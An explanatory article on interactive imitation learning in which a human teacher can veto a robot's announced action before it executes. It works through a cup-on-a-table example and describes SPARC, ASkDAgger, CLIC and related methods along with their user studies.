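# Interactive imitation learning with a teacher who can stop a robot's action before it executes

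## How robots learn from a teacher, and when the teacher can step in

In interactive imitation learning, a person trains a robot by correcting it while it works. In one form, the robot announces each action shortly before carrying it out. The person, called the teacher, can allow the action or replace it with another, and the robot, called the learner, adjusts its behaviour based on either response. If the teacher catches a bad action in time, the robot doesn't carry it out but still gets the correction. Researchers developed this form in the 2010s for robots used in therapy for autistic children, where a wrong action may do harm that later training can't undo.

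### A cup on the edge of a table

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a machine can learn to act from rewards. A small example is enough to introduce these terms.

A robot has to carry a cup along the edge of a table to a tray. Two lanes run the length of the table, an edge lane beside the drop and an inner lane next to it. The cup starts in the inner lane, three steps from the tray at the far end of that lane. At each step the robot can move the cup ahead, in (away from the drop) or out (towards it). Moving out from the inner lane puts the cup in the edge lane, and moving out from the edge lane drops it on the floor and ends the task.

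The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, here the lane and the number of steps left. An *action* is one of the three moves. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In this example, the teacher follows a careful policy, always moving ahead in the inner lane and always moving in from the edge lane.

To compare policies one needs a score. Suppose that reaching the tray earns a reward of 10, that dropping the cup earns −100, and that every other step earns nothing. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

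G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. With γ = 0.9, moving ahead three times returns 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A detour through the edge lane (out, in, then ahead three times) delays the reward by two steps and returns about 6.6.

The *value* of a state under a policy is the average return to expect if the robot starts there and follows that policy from then on. Under the teacher's policy the values are these:

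| Steps left to the tray | Inner lane | Edge lane |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 |

Suppose a learner behaves exactly like the teacher, except that in the edge lane it moves out one time in twenty. In the edge lane with two steps left, the value under its policy is 0.95 × 8.1 + 0.05 × (−100), or about 2.7, which is two thirds lower than the teacher's 8.1.

### Copying recorded demonstrations

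*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) defines imitation learning broadly, as any method that trains a system to make sequences of decisions using knowledge from a teacher. The teacher is usually a person but can be another program, such as a planner that needs heavy computation. The most direct method is behavioural cloning, in which the robot learns from demonstrations. The teacher steers the robot through the task several times while a log records each state and the action the teacher chose there. A learning algorithm then fits a policy to the log, much as another algorithm might learn to label photographs from labelled examples.

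In the cup example, the teacher never leaves the inner lane, so fifty flawless demonstrations contain no data about the edge lane. The fitted policy will still produce an action there, because a model produces an output for any input, but no data constrain what that action is. It might be "ahead", which does no harm for a while, or it might be "out". Because the policy copies the teacher imperfectly, the learner will occasionally move out from the inner lane into the edge lane. There it is more likely to err again, and the next error takes it further from the states in the log.

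Suppose the table is extended to a hundred steps and the learner has a 1% chance of slipping at each. If it recovered at once from every slip, it would make one bad step on average. If it never recovered from the first slip, it would make about 37. On short routes, doubling the length nearly quadruples the expected number of bad steps, from about 0.5 in ten steps to about 2 in twenty. Never recovering is the worst case, and a real policy may generalise well enough to find its way back from a small deviation. Still, the way errors accumulate explains why a policy that matches the teacher 99 times in a hundred on the recorded states can do badly when it runs by itself. The mismatch between the states in the log and the states the learner actually meets is called covariate shift.

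The natural remedy is to teach the learner in the states that its own behaviour leads to. Celemin and colleagues compare this to learning tennis, which takes a coach who watches each attempt and responds to it, whereas a person can learn to open a door from a few instructions. Data generated by the learner's behaviour include situations that a full expert demonstration would never contain. In DAgger, a well-known algorithm of this family, the teacher labels states that the learner has visited. Celemin and colleagues also note that human teachers are inconsistent, make mistakes, and have to keep adapting to a learner whose behaviour keeps changing.

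A more immediate difficulty is that the robot has to act on a half-trained policy to reach the states where it most needs teaching. In some of those states, such as when an object is at the edge of a table, one more move could make the object fall.

### What trial and error costs

Standard reinforcement learning has this difficulty in full because it has no teacher. The learner estimates the return it can expect from each action in each state, tries actions, and shifts its estimates towards the returns that follow. If all the estimates start at zero, "out" from the edge lane looks no worse than "in" until the robot tries it and drops a cup on the floor. In a toy world with a handful of states, one broken cup may be enough to learn this. A robot that sees the table through a camera hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice, so it may have to drop many cups before it can tell in general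 which positions are dangerous.

A designer can get round this by forbidding the move or by letting the robot drop simulated cups. People are much harder to simulate than falling cups, which strengthens the case for a different method. *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) argues that reinforcement learning works where exploring and recovering from errors are quick and easy, which is why researchers usually train such systems in simulators. No simulator reproduces human behaviour well enough to prepare a robot for a lesson with a child, and a person who loses trust in the robot after some clumsy behaviour in a real lesson may never regain it. The paper concludes that such a robot must behave acceptably from the first minute, when it still knows almost nothing.

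A robot that learns from a teacher has to learn from little data. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues pointed out in their 2018 position paper, *From Evaluating to Teaching*, that even if a teacher and a robot made one decision a second, collecting the millions of examples that deep learning often relies on would take more than 250 hours.

### From hidden operators to supervised autonomy

Researchers who used robots in therapy sessions with autistic children already had a way around the problem. In a technique called Wizard of Oz, an operator made all the robot's decisions and controlled it remotely, without the child knowing. Esteban, Baxter and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children* that this requires an additional person in every session and, because the robot keeps no record of how the session went, more hours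 of work afterwards. Their own trials with remotely controlled robots also did not show that the therapy was always better than standard treatment. The robot seemed as good or better for turn-taking, most children did about equally well with either for joint attention, and the robot seemed less effective for imitation.

Thill, Pop and colleagues (2012) argued in *Robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorders with (partially) autonomous control*, a paper about the field's future, that robots should become substantially more autonomous so that they could adapt to individual children over longer periods, "while remaining under the ultimate supervision of a therapist".

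Supervision can mean several things. In the 1970s, engineers built undersea manipulators that ran short routines while an operator watched and could take over partway through. Esteban and colleagues wanted stricter supervision for therapy. They reasoned that full autonomy was unrealistic and undesirable, because the robot's policy would never be perfect and every action had to suit the child, the therapeutic goals and the moment. Under what they called *supervised autonomy*, the therapist gives the robot goals, the robot works towards them by itself, and the supervisor can override every action before it executes. The same paper also describes weaker arrangements, in which the therapist can overrule the robot at any time, or the robot calls on the therapist when it cannot interpret a situation. Neither of these guarantees that anyone sees an action before it happens.

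Senft, Baxter and colleagues had already described a working version of the strict arrangement in 2015, in *SPARC* (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies). Other researchers had suggested recording a hidden operator's actions over several sessions and training a robot on the records afterwards. Senft and colleagues objected that this yields a fixed policy, while a child may behave differently from one session to the next. In SPARC, the robot learns during the session by proposing actions, which the therapist corrects. As the proposals improve, the therapist intervenes less often, but Senft and colleagues note that the therapist still has to pay as much attention as before.

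The interface was simple. The supervisor had a screen with four buttons, for prompting the child, giving positive feedback, giving negative feedback, and waiting. Two seconds after each move by the child, or after five seconds in which nothing happened, the robot displayed the name of an action and a countdown. If the supervisor did nothing for three seconds, the robot carried out the action. If the supervisor pressed a different button, the robot did that instead. (In this first test a second robot played the part of the child.)

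Transferred to the cup, the loop runs as follows.

1. The learner observes the state. Say the cup is in the edge lane, two steps from the tray.
2. It draws a proposed action from its policy. Most of the time this will be "in"; this time it is "out".
3. It announces the proposal, on a screen or in some other way that the teacher can read at a glance.
4. It waits. The time between announcement and execution is the review window.
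5. The teacher lets the proposal pass, or vetoes it and chooses a replacement action, here "in".
6. The robot executes whichever action has come out of the review. Only now does anything change in the world.
7. The learner updates its policy, and the loop starts again from the new state.

SPARC's update rule is only one way for a learner to interpret a veto. The method also changed over the years. In the 2015 version, the supervisor could only respond to proposals. In 2019, Senft and colleagues let the teacher start with a robot that acted only when the teacher selected an action, as a hidden operator would. The algorithm began suggesting actions once the teacher's choices had given it something to learn from. Senft and colleagues likened this to predictive text on a phone.

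During training, the robot follows the executed policy, a mixture of the learner's actions that the teacher lets through and the teacher's replacements for the rest. The earlier learner, which moves out of the edge lane one time in twenty, has a value of 2.7 with two steps to go and no teacher. If the teacher catches every such proposal and replaces it with "in", the executed policy has the teacher's own value, 8.1. If the teacher misses one in ten, the value is still about 7.6. The executed policy provably does at least as well as the teacher under certain conditions, which are mainly requirements on the teacher.

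However, good executed behaviour does not guarantee a good learner. A teacher who vetoes every move out of the inner lane keeps the cup safe and corrects the learner where it goes wrong, which recorded demonstrations cannot do. But the vetoes also keep the learner from ever entering the edge lane, so if it later gets there without supervision, it will know no more about that lane than a learner trained only on recordings.

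### What makes an intervention preemptive

People correct robots in many ways, and it matters which of them count as a veto. The 2018 paper by Senft and colleagues uses the term human control for the teacher's capacity to ensure that the robot does what the teacher wants. For this the teacher must be able to pre-empt any action that the robot is about to execute, and to select any action for it instead. One can break this down into four conditions. An intervention is preemptive, and so a veto in the strict sense, if

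1. the teacher sees the specific action that the learner proposes,
2. the teacher sees it before it has any effect on the world,
3. the teacher can stop it, and
4. the teacher can supply a replacement.

If the teacher does not see the specific action, the announcement is only a warning light: the robot is about to do something, and the teacher can halt it on suspicion or hope for the best. If the teacher cannot stop the action, the announcement is a forecast. The need for a replacement is less obvious, since stopping "out" already saves the cup. But a robot that has stopped in front of a waiting child is still doing something, and perhaps the wrong thing. SPARC's first interface treated "wait" as an action like any other, with its own button. A bare refusal also teaches very little when the robot has many options. The robot tutor that Senft and colleagues take as their example could choose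 among 655 actions, and striking out one of them leaves 654. (To spare the teacher 655 buttons, they had the interface infer the intended action from what she did with a picture of the game on her screen.)

An emergency stop is not a veto because it doesn't meet the condition about timing. Suppose the teacher presses a stop button after the arm has begun to swing the cup outward. The cup may well survive, but the teacher reacted to a movement without ever seeing a proposed action, and the state has already changed. A plain stop button also offers no replacement action. If the teacher then steers the robot for a while, this is usually called a takeover, and there is a family of methods that learn from takeovers.

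Whether a stop comes before an action depends on how finely the motion is divided. If "move out" is a single action, the stop came after it had begun. If the robot instead announces and executes each centimetre separately, with a pause in between, pressing the button after the first centimetre may be a valid veto of the second. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to choose a unit of action first. Smaller units leave less room for harm between reviews, but they give the teacher many more announcements to review per minute.

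A robot that acts only after an explicit yes meets all four conditions, with a review window that stays open until the teacher answers, but waiting makes it slower. Senft and colleagues allow a proposal to run at once, after a short delay, or only after approval, depending on the method and the context. A proposal that runs at once falls outside the definition because the teacher has no chance to review it. But approval can come too late. In their example, a partly self-driving car detects an obstacle and has to brake. It may not be able to wait for permission, yet braking hard for no reason is also dangerous because it surprises the drivers behind. They suggest dividing actions into types, each with its own form of announcement and approval. That seems sensible, but the teacher still could not veto the braking, because it has to happen before a person could read the proposal.

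Silence is the hardest response to interpret, and it is also the usual one, because SPARC takes less work than remote control by letting the teacher approve actions passively. The four conditions concern what the teacher sees and can do. A teacher who reads the proposal, finds it acceptable and does nothing has met all four. If the teacher was looking at the child during the three-second countdown, the first condition fails for that action, even though the countdown ran as usual. A log of button presses is identical in both cases. In the 2019 version, Senft and colleagues assume that any action the teacher has not cancelled is acceptable, so the learner receives the same signal whether the teacher agreed or was looking elsewhere.

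## Learning from an action that was never carried out

People often react to what a robot is about to do. When researchers ask volunteers to score a robot's last action, some volunteers score the next one instead. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) compared this to an adult's reaction when a child walks towards a dangerous street. The adult reacts to the child's intention, before the child has done anything wrong. Knox and his colleagues designed a robot that could learn from such reactions three years before SPARC.

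### Scoring an intention

They started from TAMER, a method in which a person trains a robot by pressing buttons for reward and punishment. People press late, so the algorithm first estimates which recent actions each press referred to. It then fits a model that predicts how much reward the person would give for each action in each state, and the robot takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Unlike the return defined earlier, this prediction does not add up later rewards, because Knox and colleagues treat each press as a judgement that already accounts for the action's long-term effects.

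Nexi, a humanoid robot on two wheels, could move forward or backward, turn left or right, or stay still. It learned through TAMER to face its trainer and keep its distance, and in simulation it took under five minutes to learn to follow a person. A bad move wasted more time than it took to carry out, because the robot then had to return to where it had been.

In the extended version, Nexi speaks the name of its next action, such as "left", while it carries out the current one. The trainer has four buttons, two for scoring what the robot has done and two for scoring what it has announced. The algorithm keeps one window of recently executed actions and another of recently announced ones, and spreads the credit from each press over the entries in the matching window. Suppose the robot with the cup announces "ahead" and then "out", and the trainer presses the negative button for announced actions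 half a second later. Most of the blame might go to "out" and a little to "ahead", in case the trainer was slow and meant the earlier announcement.

Each entry in the second window pairs the announced action with the state in which the robot predicts it will carry it out. The entries from both windows go into a single training set, so the model learns from a punished announcement exactly as it does from a punished action. Knox and colleagues write that "intending the event is sufficient" for the robot to learn to avoid a catastrophe.

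This is not strictly a veto. The trainer gives a score but no replacement action, and the paper describes no rule that cancels an announced action after a bad score. The system was a prototype, and although Knox and colleagues expected feedback on intentions to improve training considerably, they had not yet compared training with and without it.

### What a veto or a silence tells the learner

From a veto with a replacement, the learner finds out that the teacher rejects one action in this state and prefers another. How much information each part carries depends on the number of possible actions. With three moves, rejecting "out" leaves two candidates, and the replacement identifies the right one. For the robot tutor with 655 actions, if exactly one action is right and all are equally likely beforehand, the rejection carries about 0.002 bits of information and the replacement about 9.4,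 where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. In most real tasks several actions are acceptable, and then the replacement identifies one of them without ruling out the others.

How reliably silence indicates an acceptable proposal depends on the teacher's attention and the learner's skill. Suppose a practised learner makes an unacceptable proposal one time in twenty, and the teacher catches nine in ten of these and never vetoes a good proposal. Then 955 of 1,000 proposals pass, and 5 of those are unacceptable. A beginner, by contrast, might pick one of the three moves at random in the edge lane, where this teacher accepts only "in". The table gives the share of passed proposals that the teacher would have rejected on inspection.

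| Learner | Teacher catches nine in ten | Teacher catches half | Nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised (5% unacceptable) | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5% |
| Beginner (67% unacceptable) | 17% | 50% | 67% |

Silence is therefore least reliable at the start of training, when the learner has the most to learn from it.

People also differ in what they mean by silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, criticised earlier algorithms for assuming that all trainers give feedback in the same way. A survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), describes trainers who reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, trainers who do the opposite, and trainers who hardly respond at all. Silence suggests a mistake if it comes from the first kind of trainer and approval if it comes from the second.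 In an experiment covered by the survey, Cederborg and colleagues told trainers what the learner would take their silence to mean, and the learner did well only if it interpreted silence that way.

A veto interface makes a teacher's silence less ambiguous. The robot carries out any proposed action the teacher doesn't stop, so a teacher who disapproves has a reason to intervene, and silence can be treated as a form of consent. Silence is still ambiguous when the teacher rarely responds.

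Neither signal shows what the stopped action would have done. When the teacher replaces "out" with "in", the learner doesn't see the cup fall or find out how much worse "out" would have been. In the edge lane with two steps left, "out" loses 100 points, whereas "in" is worth 8.1 if the teacher acts from then on. But "ahead" is also worth 8.1 there, because the teacher can bring the cup in at the next step. A teacher who always moves the cup in at once will veto both "out" and "ahead", and the log doesn't distinguish the veto that prevents a fall from the one that only reflects the teacher's habit.

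### SPARC's update, line by line

Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, combined SPARC with reinforcement learning. They tested it with volunteers in a simulated kitchen, where a virtual robot called Sophie learns to bake a cake. The learner keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s, and repeats these steps:

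1. Choose the action with the highest Q in the current state.
2. Look at the object or place that the action involves. This is the announcement.
3. Wait two seconds for a command.
4. If the teacher commands another action, switch to it and set the reward r to 0.5. Otherwise keep the proposal and set r to 0.25.
5. Execute the action.
6. Update the number for the executed action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a)]

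The learning rate α sets how much an action's number changes at each update. The rejected action gets no reward, and its number doesn't change. A command gives a larger reward than silence, so that the actions a teacher actively selects get more reinforcement.

This rule takes the maximum over actions in the current state, whereas standard Q-learning takes it over actions in the next state, which propagates the value of a later reward back to the states that lead to it. The difference looks deliberate, because Senft and colleagues print the standard rule in a footnote and explain that theirs does not propagate rewards, so that whatever the robot learns comes from the teacher. They expected standard Q-learning to perform better and regarded their results as a lower bound.

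Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and every Q-value starts at zero. The cup is in the edge lane, and the robot visits this state three times.

| Visit | Proposal | Teacher | Calculation | New value of Q(in) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | out | commands "in" | 0 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) | 0.25 |
| 2 | in | silent | 0.25 + 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.25) | 0.3625 |
| 3 | in | silent | 0.3625 + 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.9 × 0.3625 − 0.3625) | 0.469 |

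One veto is enough to change the learner's proposal. After that, each time the teacher stays silent, Q(in) rises towards 2.5, which strengthens the new proposal. Under the standard rule, the second visit would have left Q(in) at 0.25 if the learner's values for the inner lane were all still zero.

Q(out) remains at zero throughout, and so does Q(ahead), although nobody has ever rejected "ahead" here. The table cannot distinguish a forbidden move from an untried one. This is harmless while "in" is available, but if something blocks the inner lane, the robot has no reason to prefer "ahead" to "out". (Some other methods penalise blocked actions instead.)

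Staying silent by mistake does more damage. Suppose the robot proposes "out" from the inner lane and the teacher fails to stop it. The cup enters the edge lane, where the robot has learned to move in, and returns to the inner lane, where "out" now has the highest value. The cup can go back and forth like this until someone intervenes. Senft and colleagues describe similar loops, in which the robot moves left and then right, and say that the teacher has to break them by hand. In the worked example, Q(out) in the inner lane rises to 0.125, 0.244, 0.357 and 0.464 over four missed proposals. If the teacher then commands "ahead", Q(ahead) rises from zero to 0.459, which is still just below Q(out), so the robot proposes "out" once more. If the teacher had missed only one proposal, a single command would have been enough to raise Q(ahead) above Q(out).

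### More than silence or a command

*ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) gives the teacher more ways to respond. The method is for robots that already have skills such as grasping and placing but must learn where to apply them. When the robot is uncertain, it shows its plan on a screen and waits for the teacher's answer.

Suppose the command is to insert the red bolt at location 3, and the robot plans to insert the green bolt at location 5. If the plan were correct, the teacher could validate it, and the robot would execute it and store it as a demonstration. Because it is wrong, the teacher demonstrates the correct plan by clicking on the red bolt and the hole at location 3. The teacher can also relabel the wrong plan with the command it would have fulfilled, "insert the green bolt at location 5". The robot then stores that plan as a success for the new command, even though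 it never executed it, so one rejected plan produces two training examples.

The algorithm gives a validated plan the label r = 1, a demonstration that replaced a rejected plan r = −1, and a relabelled plan r = 0. The label helps to determine how often training returns to each example, through a priority

p = 1 − r (b^(1−c) − 1) / (b − 1)

Here c combines the robot's uncertainty with the age of the example, and b is a constant. The robot trains most often on examples where it was confident but wrong. With the settings Luijkx and colleagues used, a new example with an uncertainty of 0.2 has c = 0.1. Its priority is 1.77 if the teacher had to replace the plan and 0.23 if the teacher validated it. They then raise priorities to the power 1.5, so the robot trains on the corrected example about twenty times as often as on the validated one.

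ASkDAgger was tested in simulation on four tabletop tasks, with ten agents trained for each setting and 300 demonstrations per agent. It matched or beat three other methods that ask for help selectively, and the teacher had to demonstrate much less. Its lead was clearer on objects that had not appeared in any training command. The agents had sometimes reached for these objects by mistake, and relabelling had turned those mistakes into training examples. On a real arm that inserted bolts into a model engine, most of the new examples late in training were validations.

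In a recording of the engine task, the teacher took 3.7 seconds on average to validate a plan, 7.0 to give a demonstration and 7.5 to relabel. But when Luijkx and colleagues included the robot's time, relabelling was by far the fastest. It took about 8 seconds in all, compared with 37 to 40 for an executed plan, because the robot didn't have to carry out the relabelled plan. This comparison depends on the task and the interface. The researchers also calculated that if every response takes the teacher the same effort, ASkDAgger requires the most teacher effort of the methods during training, a drawback to weigh against its better performance on unfamiliar objects.

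ASkDAgger does not treat a plan as approved just because the teacher didn't object, since the robot acts without showing the teacher its plan when it is confident. In the tabletop experiments, the robot aimed to ask the teacher about 90% of the plans that would fail. It also asked about a random fifth of all plans, so the uncertainty threshold had to catch 87.5% of the failures, and the random questions would catch a fifth of the rest. To set the threshold, the algorithm has to guess which of the unreviewed plans would have failed. In a test on handwritten digits with the same 90% target, it caught 89.9% of the errors with these guesses and only 62.8% without them, because the answers it had received came mostly from uncertain cases and did not represent the rest.

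The method also requires the teacher to judge a plan before it runs. In the simulated experiments, the teacher was a program that executed each plan, checked the result and then reset the world. Human teachers have to predict the result, so these experiments do not show how well people would validate and relabel.

### How closely to copy the replacement

Some corrections, such as those to a robot's speed or direction, are a matter of degree. A teacher who slows a robot to 2 centimetres per second probably doesn't mean exactly 2. In *From Action Labels to Sets*, Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026) therefore turn each correction into a set of acceptable actions. In its simplest form, the set contains every action closer to the teacher's action than to the robot's.

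Suppose the robot proposes to move the cup outward at 4 cm/s, and the teacher replaces this with 2 cm/s inward. If outward speeds are positive, the midpoint between 4 and −2 is 1, so every speed below 1 is acceptable. Later the robot proposes −6, which is too fast, and the teacher again chooses −2. The midpoint is now −4, so the acceptable range shrinks to between −4 and 1. The range still includes some slow outward movement, which further corrections may rule out. Behavioural cloning would have aimed for exactly −2 from the start.

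When actions have several dimensions, the method, called CLIC, gives the set one of two shapes. A cone that opens from the robot's action towards the teacher's suits teachers who indicate only a direction. A ball around the teacher's action suits teachers who supply a complete replacement. If the ball shrinks to a point, CLIC becomes ordinary behavioural cloning. Training shifts the policy's probability into the set but keeps the new policy close to the current one, because the set may also contain bad actions.

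For a single state in which the good actions form one connected region, Li and colleagues prove that the sets eventually rule out every bad action, on three conditions:

- the policy always gives some probability to the actions that remain,
- the teacher has some chance of correcting any bad action, and
- every set contains at least one good action.

In practice, a robot rarely receives two corrections in exactly the same state, so CLIC relies on a neural network to apply what it has learned to similar states.

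Li and colleagues tested CLIC on four simulated tasks with a scripted teacher. The table gives average success rates and includes Diffusion Policy, a strong imitation method that treats each replacement as an exact target.

| Corrections | CLIC with cones | CLIC with balls | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| With random noise | 91% | 93% | 34% |
| Direction only | 93% | 0% | 2% |

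CLIC performs much better when the teacher is inexact, and no worse when the teacher is exact. The 0% illustrates the third condition. When a correction gives only a direction, the corrected action is just a small step in that direction, so a small ball around it doesn't contain any good action.

When a real robot arm had to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one, CLIC succeeded from eight of ten hard starting positions. Diffusion Policy, trained on the data collected with CLIC, succeeded from three. When Li and colleagues retrained CLIC on the stored data, it did about as well as before, so its advantage came from how it used the corrections.

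In CLIC as published, the robot executes its action before the teacher corrects it, so CLIC is not a veto method. But its learning rule needs only a rejected action and its replacement, and a vetoed proposal would work equally well as the rejected action. CLIC does not learn from actions the teacher leaves uncorrected. Li and colleagues see this as a weakness, because a learner that starts well gets few corrections and so has little to learn from.

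### Corrections for states the robot never reached

Early vetoes can leave the learner unprepared for places like the edge lane. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, addressed this by predicting the states that an early intervention prevents. Before the robot acts, a program predicts where the robot would be over the next ten steps if it kept repeating its proposed action. The teacher sees this path on a screen and takes over for the ten steps if the path leads to a collision. The algorithm then records that the teacher prefers their own action to the robot's, both in the current state and in the first few predicted states. The driving experiments used four predicted states, so each correction yielded five preferences, four of them for positions that the car never reached.

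Training combines imitation of the teacher's actions with a loss for each preference:

−log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s))

Here a⁺ is the teacher's action, a⁻ is the robot's action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The constant β is positive, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the probability of a⁺ rises relative to that of a⁻.

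The difficulty is that the teacher chose a⁺ for the current state. A gentle turn that avoids a parked truck from twenty metres away may be useless from five. Cai and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the gap between the teacher's expected return and the learner's is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

where ε is the remaining training error, δ_pref measures how far the borrowed corrections differ from what the teacher would really do in the predicted states, and δ_dist measures how far the recorded states differ from those the learner visits. Using more predicted states reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. In the driving simulator, success peaked at four predicted states and then declined.

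Five students acted as teachers in that simulator. After 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them under human control, the learner completed 76% of its test drives. The best competing method reached 46% and needed 4,900 steps of human control. With a trained network as the teacher, the method also did better than its competitors on two simulated robot-arm tasks, wiping a table and fitting a metal ring over a peg. Cai and colleagues have not tried it on a real robot.

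In one of their comparisons, with the network as teacher, the full method succeeded in 81% of test drives. When they replaced the rejected actions in the preference data with random ones, success fell to 38%. The random actions may have caused some of that drop, since training pushes the policy away from them even when they are good. Still, the result suggests that it matters which action the teacher rejected, and SPARC's update discards that information.

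A teacher's silence is weaker evidence of approval than it appears from the screen, because the predicted path is calculated as if the robot repeated one action ten times, while the algorithm actually draws a new action at every step. A teacher who lets the path stand has approved a prediction, and nobody reviews the last nine actions individually before the robot executes them.

### Does the robot learn only the teacher's opinion?

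When a teacher stops an action before it executes, the robot doesn't observe what the action would have done. Suppose one robot works on a table above a bare floor and another on a table above a safety net that the teacher hasn't noticed. At both tables, the teacher vetoes "out", the action that goes over the edge. The two robots receive the same data, so no algorithm can work out from it which robot has the net. They can learn only what the teacher believes about going over the edge.

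Senft and colleagues accept this for SPARC and describe it as a shift to "learning from the users preferences". The simulated kitchen gives a reward of +1 for a finished cake and −1 for a failure, but SPARC's update doesn't use these rewards. The robot still sees what follows each replacement action and each proposal the teacher allows, and Senft and colleagues suggest a future version that would learn from these results as well as from the teacher. The objection would then apply only to the vetoed actions.

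For some tasks, the teacher's opinion is also what the robot should learn. Volunteers taught Sophie 47 different ways to bake the cake in 79 successful trials, and a robot that adopts its owner's way has arguably done its job. The learner that copies the habit of moving in at once from the edge lane is no worse off for it.

Where consequences matter, learning from a correction depends heavily on the teacher's judgement, which *Q-OIL* (2026) measured directly. Eight people with experience of remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and corrected it when they saw fit. *Q-OIL* compared each human action with the robot's by the return that optimal behaviour could still achieve afterwards. The human action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and the low end of that range is barely above chance. These people were steering an arm by hand, often after it had stalled,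 and a teacher who only has to choose between "in" and "out" should do much better. For fine movements, though, the result is evidence against any rule that assumes the replacement action is right, and it favours looser rules such as CLIC's sets.

A teacher's judgement of the same action can also change. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes an experiment in which people trained a virtual dog whose behaviour the researchers had programmed in advance. The trainers tended to score the same step positively if the dog had behaved badly before and negatively if it had not. Similarly, teachers with a veto may let a clumsy action pass from an untrained robot but reject it from a trained one. SPARC would record the teacher's early silence as approval, and a later veto would not lower the value the action had gained.

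## User studies of teaching with a veto

In their 2017 study, Senft and colleagues asked 40 people to teach Sophie, the robot in the simulated kitchen, to bake a cake. Each person used both SPARC and a method in which the teacher scores actions after the robot carries them out. In 2019, much the same group published a field study with a physical robot, 75 schoolchildren and one teacher.

### Baking a cake with two methods

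Sophie's kitchen has a shelf, a table and an oven, and five objects: flour, eggs, a bowl, a spoon and a tray. The robot can move left or right and pick up, drop or use an object. Making a cake takes at least 28 actions. Many mistakes, such as putting the spoon in the oven, end the attempt and reset the kitchen.

The method that competed with SPARC was Interactive Reinforcement Learning, which Thomaz and Breazeal described in 2008. The teacher moves a slider to reward or punish the robot's last action, and the robot combines this score with the rewards built into the task. The method also has three aids:

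- The teacher can click on an object in front of the robot, and the robot then does something with that object.
- When several actions seem equally good to the robot, it looks at the objects involved, so the teacher can see that it is uncertain.
- After a punishment, the robot tries to undo what it did.

With SPARC, the robot announced each action with its gaze, and the teacher could click on any object or place to command a different action. Clicks in Interactive Reinforcement Learning gave the teacher less control because they could not send the robot to another part of the kitchen. Both systems used the same learning algorithm.

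The participants were students and local residents, 25.6 years old on average. They rated their familiarity with machine learning at 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Half began with SPARC and half with Interactive Reinforcement Learning. After three sessions, everyone switched to the other system for three more. In each session, participants trained the robot for as long as they liked, up to 25 minutes, and then clicked a button labelled "Sophie is ready". The robot then made one attempt without help. Its score was the number of steps it completed out of six:

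1. Put the bowl on the table.
2. Add the flour or the eggs.
3. Add the other ingredient.
4. Mix them with the spoon.
5. Pour the batter into the tray.
6. Put the tray in the oven.

Senft and colleagues had already reported the results of the first session in a 2016 workshop paper. The table gives the medians for the 20 people who used each system.

| First session | SPARC | Interactive Reinforcement Learning |
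|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in the test | 6 | 0 |
| Failures during teaching | 3 | 9 |
| Teaching time | 9.0 minutes | 16.3 minutes |
| Commands, rewards and other inputs | 141 | 248 |

SPARC had higher test scores and fewer failures than the other system in all six sessions, whichever system people had used first. The evidence that it needs fewer inputs is weaker, because that difference was statistically significant in only two of the six sessions after Senft and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

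Teaching times fell with practice. These are the medians in minutes:

| System | First session with it | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC, used first | 8.97 | 3.57 | 2.49 |
| SPARC, used second | 3.97 | 2.45 | 1.53 |
| Interactive Reinforcement Learning, used first | 16.3 | 7.44 | 6.17 |
| Interactive Reinforcement Learning, used second | 9.36 | 5.18 | 3.01 |

People who already knew the kitchen needed less than half as long for their first session with SPARC as people who were new to it, so it was important to balance the order of the methods. The shorter teaching times with Interactive Reinforcement Learning don't clearly show progress, because test scores stayed low and participants may have given up early. Senft and colleagues suspect that they lost motivation.

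SPARC users could have stopped every failure, yet the median number of failures in the first session was three. By the third session with SPARC, the median was zero in both groups, and the median test score was six. Senft and colleagues attribute the early failures largely to the interface. Participants first had to work out what the robot's gaze meant and which actions were available, and a teacher who can't tell what the robot is proposing can't use a veto to prevent failures.

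The paper reports 79 successful trials with SPARC. If each of the 120 SPARC sessions was one trial, about a third ended without a cake. Some participants clicked on an object that the robot needed two actions to reach, and assumed that it would plan both. Others kept trying the same command to get the robot out of a loop.

After three sessions with each system, participants rated its workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. For the first system participants used, the average rating was 8.95 with SPARC and 12.9 with Interactive Reinforcement Learning. The gap was wider for the second system they used, with averages of 7.44 for SPARC and 13.9 for Interactive Reinforcement Learning.

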